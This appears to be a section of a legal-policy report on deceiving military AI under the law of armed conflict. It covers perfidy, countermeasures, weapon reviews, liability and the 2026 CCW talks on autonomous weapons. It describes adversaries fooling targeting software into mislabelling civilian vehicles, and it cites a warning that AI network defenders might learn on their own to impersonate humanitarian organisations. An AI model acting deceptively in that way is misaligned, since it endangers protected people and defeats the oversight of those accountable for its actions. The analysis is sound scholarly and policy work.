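Perfidy breaks this rule only if it leads to someone's death, injury or capture. Price (2020) gives the example of a force that sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce just to delay the enemy. If nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result, the force hasn't broken this rule, but it has broken Article 38, which forbids misuse of the flag of truce, the red cross and other protective emblems whatever the result.

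The ban on misusing emblems doesn't depend on what anyone believes, which makes it easier to apply to machines. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) discusses an example from the legal scholar Bill Boothby, in which an AI weapon holds its fire when it detects a white flag and an enemy exploits this to attack people. Whether or not that is perfidy, the enemy has misused a flag of truce.

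The law is less clear when an object displays no emblem that a person would recognise but makes the software label it "Red Cross personnel". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records a similar disagreement among its experts over whether a false email from a Red Cross address would break the rule if it didn't show the emblem. Kwik points out another difficulty. The people using the object may see that the enemy's weapons ignore them without ever learning which label the software gave them.

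### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

Article 37 describes perfidy as leading an adversary "to believe" something about legal protection. Price argues that only people can believe or trust, so perfidy requires deceiving a person. He also argues that the article protects an adversary from being killed, injured or captured, none of which can happen to a computer. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

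Price was writing about cyber operations and responding to the majority of the Tallinn experts. The experts had considered an attacker who kills someone by making a pacemaker accept false instructions as genuine. Most thought this was perfidy, although no person had been deceived. The minority replied that confidence requires a human.

Price also thinks extending the rule to machines would be a mistake. He argues that the bans on misusing emblems and attacking civilians already cover the worst cases, and that a wider rule would restrict useful cyber operations. He wrote mainly about computer networks, where almost everything an operation can hide behind is civilian. His argument is weaker on a road, where a soldier can hide behind a tree without pretending to be a civilian.

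Until recently, lawyers writing about deceiving military AI mostly agreed with Price's conclusion. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that machines "cannot be fooled into anything" because they only carry out their programming. In August 2025 Velenczei judged that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible", though she noted a debate about whether the law should change.

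Both have since changed their position. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), they and Samuel White argue that existing law already covers deliberate perfidy against a machine. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that an enemy's software classifies as medical, so the enemy's weapons hold their fire. The convoy then launches an attack that kills people. No human has looked at the convoy, but the attackers have exploited the other side's obedience to the law.

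White, Kwik and Velenczei propose treating reliance functionally, so that a system relies on a sign of protection if the sign causes it to hold back as the law requires, whatever happens inside the computer. Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox, in which weapons become easier to exploit the more faithfully an army programs them to spare ambulances and surrendering soldiers. If the law allowed such exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and people who really are wounded or surrendering would suffer as a result.

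This is a good argument about the purpose of the rule, but it doesn't fully answer Price's argument about the wording, because the ordinary meaning of "believe" still favours him. Different courts may also reach different results. A court deciding whether a state has broken the treaty can give considerable weight to its purpose. The International Criminal Court must interpret crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy, so "one or more persons" would be a serious obstacle to convicting anyone. No court appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026.

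The disagreement matters most when no one supervises the weapon. Kwik accepted even in 2024 that perfidy is easier to argue if an operator cancels a strike because the software's output leads them to believe that the target is protected. The Tallinn experts also noted that the person deceived need not be the person harmed.

On either view, perfidy requires intent. A soldier whose clothing merely stops a detector from finding them has not invited anyone to treat them as a civilian. Intent is harder to identify when software works out the deception by itself. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (December 2025) summarised a warning by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that AI agents defending computer networks might learn to imitate humanitarian organisations because doing so makes attackers stop. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave such cases out of their definition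 and say it is still an open question what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply to them.

### When does a countermeasure become an attack?

A lawful ruse can still get civilians killed. If an enemy's deception causes a drone to hit the wrong vehicle, it matters legally who carried out the attack, because the strictest duties to protect civilians fall on the attacker.

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". Sending computer code is not violent in itself, but lawyers have come to treat a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Altering the look of a vehicle is not violent in itself either, and Kwik applies the same test to the deception of AI. For him, whether a deception is an attack depends on what the deceiver wants and can foresee.

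| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception itself an attack? |
|---|---|
| Hit the forces of the army using it | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything other than the real target | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make more errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook a real target | Usually not |

This classification is a scholar's proposal, not treaty law. Kwik accepts that hiding a target could also count as an attack if it damaged the enemy's operations badly enough. That would make little practical difference, because a weapon that does not fire seldom endangers civilians.

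The first two rows are the least controversial. Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) gives Kwik's fictional example, based on the 3D-printed turtle. An enemy hands out objects that the software in an occupying army's automatic guns mistakes for rifles, and the guns kill civilians. Because the enemy intended this, Kwik classifies handing out the objects as an attack on the civilians, carried out with the occupying army's guns. It breaks Article 51 of the Protocol and may be a war crime.

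#### Intending harm and merely foreseeing it

Lawyers disagree more about a deceiver who only wants to be safe and doesn't care where the weapon goes instead. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another non-binding expert text, deals with people who interfere with a weapon without fully taking it over. Responsibility passes to them if they choose what it hits, or intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will become indiscriminate, they may breach other duties, but the army using the weapon apparently remains the attacker. Boothby similarly distinguishes taking control of a weapon from a *parry*, which only turns the violence away from its intended target.

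Kwik would hold the deceiver responsible as an attacker in the foreseeable cases too. The army using the weapon may be unable to detect the deception before the strike. If the deceiver doesn't count as an attacker, perhaps nobody is in a position to weigh the danger to civilians.

This protects civilians better, but it may make much ordinary self-defence count as an attack. Kwik compares smoke that blinds guided bombs to the fourth row of the table, because whoever makes the smoke can't control where the bombs land. By his test, using smoke in a town would seem to be an attack whenever stray bombs were foreseeable. Yet his Articles of War post gives a smokescreen as an example of something that isn't an attack in itself.

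The same problem arises in a case from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that Britain wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. If officials could foresee where the bombs would fall, then under his test Britain seems to have been carrying out an attack, which is a strange description of a country trying to survive an air campaign. Boothby's idea of a parry fits this case better, but it leaves the people in those neighbourhoods with less legal protection.

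The minibus is easier to classify. An enemy who alters a particular civilian vehicle so that a drone mistakes it for a military one has chosen what the drone will hit. If they knew that people would be inside, they would be responsible as an attacker under both the *Oslo Manual* and Kwik's analysis, even if they only wanted to save one of their own trucks.

#### The duties that remain without an attack

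Even if a deception isn't an attack, the deceiver has legal duties. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of those operations, as far as feasible. Kwik concludes that nobody may use a deception if it will obviously cause a weapon to fire into a crowded street. However, a deceiver who isn't an attacker doesn't have to assess proportionality.

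The treaty doesn't settle how likely or how close the harm must be. Kwik gives the example of someone who tampers with an enemy's system a month before its use, so that it will fire too readily. He thinks the harm would be too remote for a proportionality assessment, because it depends on when and where the other side decides to use the system. The tampering might still breach the duty of constant care.

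Article 51 also forbids using the presence of civilians to shield military targets. Kwik considers a deception that makes software report civilians who don't exist, so that the enemy calls off a strike as disproportionate. His first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he accepts that one could argue otherwise. Drawing fire onto a real civilian vehicle to protect a military one looks much closer to what the article forbids.

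### Reviewing a weapon that an enemy can deceive

The state that uses the weapon has duties long before the battle. Article 36 of the Protocol requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances".

Compliance with Article 36 seems to be poor. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct the reviews it requires. The United States reviews its weapons but regards this as policy, and it has denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan thinks every state must at least check a weapon before using it, because all states must ensure respect for the law of war. He considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which also covers research and development.

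The article doesn't mention deception, but Buchan lists it among the main difficulties in reviewing AI. In his example, which closely resembles the minibus case, an enemy changes the appearance of a school bus so that a weapon mistakes it for a military transport. In his view, technical experts have to convince the reviewers that the system is predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, they may have to reject it. In the minibus case, a person's approval alone was inadequate.

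Susceptibility to deception can't by itself make a weapon unlawful. If it did, acoustic torpedoes would be unlawful, since they can be deceived too. The Protocol does forbid attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Boothby infers from this that a weapon must withstand known kinds of cyber interference that would make it indiscriminate. Neither he nor the Protocol sets an acceptable error rate. White, Kwik and Velenczei also treat as unresolved how a review should account for an enemy who manipulates the software's recognition of targets.

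#### Does a new deception require a new review?

Buchan thinks an existing weapon needs another review if it undergoes a material change or if the state's obligations under international law change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't be a material change, but letting defensive software pursue an enemy on the enemy's own networks would be. He rejects the view that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life, a view Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons.

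A new enemy deception changes neither the weapon nor the law, so Buchan's test doesn't clearly require a new review, even if the deception makes the weapon far more dangerous to civilians. The American directive is stricter here, because a substantial change in the enemy's expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. Retraining the software to resist the deception might count as a material change and so need a legal review.

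Software that only recommends targets may need a review too. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender program is a "means of warfare" under Article 36 because it helps people choose whom to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its policy would cover such a program only if it were part of one. An enemy who deceives the program can cause the same wrong strike whether or not it is part of a weapon system.

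### Checking the target and calling off the attack

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Other treaties define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The law therefore doesn't require certainty, and a commander may act on information that turns out to be false.

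A commander's knowledge of the weapon's weaknesses changes what the duty requires. Kwik writes that commanders may rely on a favourable review by their own armed forces but must stay alert to signs that an enemy is targeting the system. Suppose the unit that attacked the minibus had already seen its software mislabel altered vehicles on that road. If clear video was available, approving a strike on the label alone would hardly count as doing everything feasible. If no clear video was available, the commander might have had to wait or use another weapon, since the same article requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons.

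Kwik holds an army responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify, so an army facing a completely new one has a better defence. This limit is reasonable, but it could reward an army for not looking for weaknesses, because an army can't easily foresee a deception it has never tested for. One answer is the duty to review weapons. Another is the duty, in Kwik's view, to keep checking systems while they are in use.

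In cases of doubt, the Protocol also requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian. It gives similar protection to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. But a successful deception removes the doubt on which these presumptions depend. The operator saw a military symbol and a high score, and had no particular reason to hesitate. Commanders who know that an enemy can produce such scores should probably treat that knowledge as a source of doubt, though the treaty doesn't address this.

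An army must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military. The treaty doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent, or whether anyone must be in a position to notice. A drone without a radio link can fly on towards a minibus that a person would have recognised at once. One can argue that launching such a drone where civilians are likely to be present already breaches the duties to take constant care and to choose suitable weapons. But not all states accept that the law requires a human to be able to intervene.

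The duty is clearer after the first wrong strike. Once commanders learn what happened to the minibus, they can't let other drones attack vehicles based on the same faulty label.

Under Article 51, each side still owes civilians all of these duties even if its enemy broke the law first. Kwik accepts this, but he also describes responsibility for the attack as passing from one side to the other, which could suggest that only one of them can be the attacker. The treaty's definition does not require that. The army launched a weapon at the minibus and the enemy made it hit civilians, so it seems simplest to hold each side to the duties that apply to what it did.

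### Is a deceived commander a war criminal?

A commander who attacks civilians by honest mistake is usually not guilty of a war crime. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, attacking civilians is a war crime when someone does it "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The commander in the minibus case wanted to destroy a military vehicle. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them.

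The law is less clear about commanders who ignored a known weakness. In the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness, which means accepting a known risk, but not ordinary negligence. On that reading, a commander who sent a drone among civilians despite knowing that the enemy was deceiving its software there could be guilty. The International Criminal Court's judges have generally taken a narrower view of intent, so the same commander might not be convicted there. National military law can also punish carelessness that isn't a war crime.

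Commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had enough information to know of them and failed to act. This rule is of little help when an autonomous weapon is deceived, because a drone isn't a subordinate, and an operator who was also deceived may have committed no crime for the commander to answer for.

The state may still be responsible when no individual is guilty. Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problems for state responsibility. The Protocol makes each side responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations, so a state can be liable for failing to verify a target even if nobody meant harm. But if its forces did everything feasible to verify the target, they may not have breached that duty, and the passengers' families would have a stronger case against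 the enemy.

A case against the enemy would depend heavily on showing what they intended or foresaw. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technical features of the deception, since a method that gives precise control over the result is unlikely to have produced it by chance. But the deceiver can remove the altered object afterwards, and probably only the army that used the weapon can examine what went wrong inside it. Kwik therefore wants armies to keep proper records and investigate after using such systems. Those records might help convict the enemy, but they might also show that the army already knew about the weakness.

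## What have states agreed on human control, and does it cover deception?

States could adopt new rules to settle questions that the law of war leaves open about deceived weapons, such as how many errors are too many and whether a person must be able to call off an attack. They decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and have met on the subject since 2014. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

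In 2019 the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, and in September 2026 the GGE adopted a longer set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Neither document is legally binding.

### The guiding principles of 2019

Under the guiding principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, but they don't require human control over each attack.

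Principle (f) comes closest to addressing deception. States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, the risk that terrorists will get hold of them, and other safeguards, including cyber-security against "hacking or data spoofing". This fits an enemy who breaks into a drone's software or sends it a false GPS position. It fits an altered minibus less well, because the camera correctly records what is in front of it and nobody has interfered with the data. The principle lists "data spoofing" under cyber-security, so applying the term to a false scene would be a stretch. The principle also requires states only to consider such safeguards.

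Principle (g) calls for risk assessments and mitigation measures in the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons. It is vaguer but may be more useful, because an army that took it seriously would have to assess the risk of deception, though the principle sets no limit on acceptable risk.

### How the draft changed

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote the rolling text and revised it after each round of talks. He circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and copied it into a draft final report on 7 July. He suggested further changes in August and issued a revised draft on 3 September, a day before the talks were due to end.

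The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debates of that last week in machine-made transcripts, which are not official records. The transcripts regularly turn "LAWS", the abbreviation for the weapons, into "laws", so a delegate's exact words are sometimes uncertain.

The table compares the December 2025 text with the versions that delegates discussed from 1 to 3 September.

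| Provision | December 2025 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent | Present |
| No use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Present | Present |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Present | Missing |
| Use only against military objects | Present | Missing |
| Description of the human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |

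The December text from the GGE on LAWS doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or an enemy who deceives a weapon's sensors. It mentions countermeasures only once, in a paragraph on weapons that can't be used lawfully. Under that paragraph, states could keep a few of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

In den Bosch removed that paragraph on 3 September. He told the United Nations meeting that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted its removal.

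### Which weapons would the rules cover?

Rules on autonomous weapons do little about deception if they don't cover most of the weapons an enemy can deceive. Shortly before the GGE adopted its report, In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description doesn't apply if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, but it does apply if they have only given the weapon a class of targets to search for.

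Norway had said, for example, that a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, but that three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not.

Drones that lock on to a target chosen by an operator therefore seem to fall outside the rules, although an enemy can deceive them too. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the tracker switched to a person nobody had selected. A weapon that did this would attack someone no human had chosen, yet its owner could argue that the rules didn't apply because an operator had chosen the original target.

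The minibus case is harder to classify. The software found the minibus and labelled it military, and the operator approved the strike. You could say the operator determined the target, or merely accepted what the software had determined. If the drone could also attack without approval, the emphasis on capability might bring it under the rules anyway. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether someone can "determine" a target while being wrong about what it is.

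South Africa wanted to describe autonomous weapons as systems that can "positively identify" their targets, to add some certainty and reliability. But a weapon too crude to positively identify anything might then not have met the description or been covered by the rules. The requirement would work better as a condition for using a weapon than as part of the definition.

Several states also wanted a weapon to fall outside the description only if people determined the circumstances of an engagement as well as its target. Singapore told the United Nations meeting on 1 September that determining the circumstances was impossible, because the weather may change and an adversary may act in ways the operator can't control. It proposed that people take the anticipated circumstances into account instead.

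This seems to be the closest any state came to raising deception in the September debates. Singapore was arguing about a definition and mentioned the adversary as a reason to expect less of the weapon's users. The same fact could support a stricter rule, requiring users who expect interference to show how the weapon copes with it.

### Predictable to whom?

Earlier drafts included the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", but the December text did not. Participants pointed this out at a January meeting, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots asked diplomats in March to restore the terms. The July draft included them again. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential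 to making human control meaningful.

At the United Nations meeting on 2 September, Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep the requirements for predictability and reliability. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine, which has more experience of these drones than most countries, regarded both requirements as common sense, since any responsible commander would want predictability and reliability.

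Deception complicates any requirement that a weapon be predictable. Suppose an enemy has captured one of the drones and found out how to make it mislabel a minibus. The drone's behaviour is now quite predictable to the enemy but not to its owner. The requirement would have to specify whose predictions count, and whether they must hold in scenes that an enemy has arranged. Hardly any camera-guided weapon could meet the requirement without a qualifier, but if weapons need only be "adequately" predictable, each state could decide for itself whether to include deception.

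The rule on testing raises the same issue. The December text called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Utrecht University, an observer, warned that dropping the word "variable" before "environments" could permit tests in too narrow a range of conditions. All three proposals could be read to require tests against an opponent who tries to fool the weapon, but stating this in the rule would be safer.

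Britain objected to the word "traceable" and preferred to refer only to explainability. It argued that "traceable", in technical usage, means that a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, which is close to explainability. Some delegates seemed to think it meant that an attack could be traced back to a responsible person.

An explanation could help an operator spot deception before the strike, unless the enemy has corrupted the explanation too. Records help investigators afterwards.

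Utrecht University proposed wording under which states should keep records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned. This was one of the week's more practical ideas, but such records, like those in ICRAC's "glass box", would reveal a deception only if they included the camera's pictures.

In den Bosch kept the four terms in his draft of 3 September and added an explanation of what they required. He also softened the sentence before them, which in December had required states to ensure that the right people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. He thought understanding was hard to ensure, so the new draft required only that these things *can* be understood. A commander who had never read the report on the drone's weaknesses might satisfy the new version if the report was clear.

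### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The December text's strongest protection against deception was probably a ban on using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". The natural reading is that a commander must be able both to anticipate the effects and to limit them.

If the commander in the minibus case had already known that the enemy was altering civilian vehicles on that road, the commander couldn't have foreseen which vehicles the drone would attack, and the ban would arguably have forbidden the mission. The ban would not have required proof that the commander meant to harm civilians, which a war crimes prosecutor normally needs.

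The ban protects much less against a new deception, because a commander with no warning of it could reasonably have expected the drone to hit military vehicles. Singapore pointed out that the law is based on the effects people expect and doesn't require perfect prediction. But the word "limited" still gives some protection against an unknown deception.

The ban also includes the phrase "as required by IHL", so it may not add anything to existing law. Panama supported the ban because it reflected the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Even if it adds nothing new, the ban would be easier to apply to a deceived drone than a general rule from 1977.

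### How often may a weapon attack?

In December, the measures for controlling a weapon's effects included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements". By 1 September, the text under discussion no longer included the limit on engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore it. The ICRC told the United Nations meeting that this limit gave concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and wasn't redundant.

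Deception is a good reason to agree with the ICRC. An armed drone with eight missiles might be allowed to search two kilometres of road for half an hour. If an enemy has altered eight civilian vehicles there to deceive it, the drone can attack all eight without breaking the limits on area and time. If it may attack only once before someone checks the result, the deception can work only once. The December text set no maximum, though, so a state could have chosen eight.

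The restriction to military objects was gone by July. The ICRC wanted a more precise restriction that would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that had carried soldiers but returned to ordinary use before the strike. A weapon set to target vehicles the army uses might still attack the bus.

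The same restriction would help somewhat against deception. The drone in the example only had to mistake the minibus for some kind of military vehicle. Under the restriction, the software would have to mistake it for something like a tank, which is probably less likely but still possible.

The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, an enemy couldn't exploit software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, because no lawful autonomous weapon would use it to choose people as targets. People inside vehicles would still be at risk.

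### "Control and human judgement"

The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and didn't use the word "meaningful". By the September session the chair had proposed "control and human judgement" instead. In this order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel welcomed the change. It had objected to the earlier phrase because readers might take it to mean continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, set limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain also preferred the new word order, arguing that only people exercise judgement, while armed forces control their weapons by many means. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one.

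A timer and a boundary on a map are forms of control that need no human attention once set. The new wording makes it easier for a state to count these as the control and the commander's decision to launch as the human judgement. Nobody would then have to look at the minibus. But the earlier wording didn't clearly require that either, because the operator who approved a symbol on a map had arguably exercised both human judgement and human control.

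Another proposed change would have made more difference to a deceived weapon. It would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. A drone without a radio link could hardly comply. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which is impossible in air defence when a threat arrives within seconds. That objection is good for a ship under missile attack, but less convincing for a drone that spends half an hour searching a road. The words Singapore quoted also didn't require the person to have any independent evidence about the target.

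The ICRC took a position between these views. It agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. By this standard, the minibus operator lacked control despite having time to reject the target, because the strike's effects were not what the operator intended. Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

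### What happened on the last day?

On Friday 4 September, In den Bosch suspended the open meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets delegates work past a deadline. The member states met again at 7.30 that evening to finish the text. Officially, they adopted the report that Friday, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday and notes that the text was not yet public.

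Four days later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The reported deletions include the four terms on predictability, the ban on weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and the cap on the number of engagements.

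The open meetings don't confirm these deletions, because states settled the last points elsewhere. In its statement that Friday, Türkiye referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as number 37, but it was number 38 in the previous morning's draft. An earlier paragraph had apparently been removed or merged with another, which fits the reported loss of the ban but doesn't prove it. The final report, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would show whether these deletions were made.

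The new description of the human role seems to have survived. In den Bosch summarised the report at the preparatory meeting, and in the transcript he describes a requirement of "controlling human judgment", evidently a mishearing of "control and human judgement". He also mentioned the requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He didn't mention predictability or the number of engagements, but a short summary would omit a good deal anyway.

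If all three deletions took place, the agreed elements give much less protection against deception than the July draft did. States would still have to follow the law of war, including the duty to verify targets. But the text would no longer include the three provisions that dealt most directly with a weapon that works well in tests and then attacks the wrong target.

### Why states wanted different rules

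States mainly disagreed about whether to have a treaty, and deception played little part in that dispute. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it.

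That leaves states a lot of discretion in how they handle deception. One state could require live video of every target, another could accept a symbol on a map, and both could claim to have human control. Austria warned that having so many different national approaches could undermine the law.

The United States was fairly positive about the draft of 3 September and thought its mix of prohibitions and regulations was sound enough to carry the discussion forward. Its main concern was that the text should describe the law correctly and separate existing law from new policy, since states belong to different treaties.

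Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, made a similar point more forcefully. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and it reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties a state already has. It also doesn't think "control and human judgement" requires constant direct control, and it doesn't want the elements to become the basis of a treaty.

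Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Keeping this material secret would deny it to enemies looking for weaknesses, but other states would have to trust a government's claim that its weapons resist deception.

India has generally defended the CCW as the right place for the talks and considered a binding treaty premature. China said India shared its worry about the definition requiring people to determine the moment of engagement. Operators of older weapons such as mines can't do that, so the requirement might have extended the rules to many weapons that aren't autonomous.

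On the other side, Brazil spoke on 31 August for 39 states, including Austria, Italy and Pakistan. They considered the June text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument within the CCW. They attached special importance to human judgement and control, and to the specific measures that put these into practice. They thought that without such measures it would be harder to keep people responsible and make sure they comply with the law.

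Austria was disappointed by the final report but still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. It argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes. The ICRC similarly found the July draft good enough to start negotiations, but thought any treaty would need its additional rules.

These arguments explain why the text got weaker as the deadline approached. States that fear a treaty have reason to remove anything that could become an obligation, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block agreement alone. States that want a treaty can accept a weak text and hope to strengthen it later.

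### The Review Conference

The number of states ready to negotiate rose from over 40 to over 70 by March 2026, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the middle of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

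The conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026) called this a minimal result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The GGE will instead keep drafting rules until 2028, according to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). States asked the group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Its next meetings are due in 2027.

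The new mandate gives states a chance to deal with deception explicitly without first settling the dispute over a treaty. They could agree that tests should include an enemy who tries to mislead the weapon, or adopt Utrecht University's sentence on records. Neither rule would require the constant human control that Israel, Singapore and Türkiye objected to. Tests against an adaptive enemy are already American policy under Directive 3000.09.

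### Votes in the General Assembly

States have been much more willing to call for action in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another draft resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against this one, as did Russia and Israel. The United Nations draft repeats that states must not use any weapon that can't comply with IHL. This principle doesn't settle the minibus case, because the same drone could comply with IHL on an empty training ground and fail to on a road where an enemy has altered the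 traffic.

These resolutions aren't binding, but they show that a large majority could start negotiations elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked. States negotiated the treaties banning antipersonnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) this way, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. A new treaty could include strict rules on deception, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia, the United States, Israel and India have joined neither of the earlier two.
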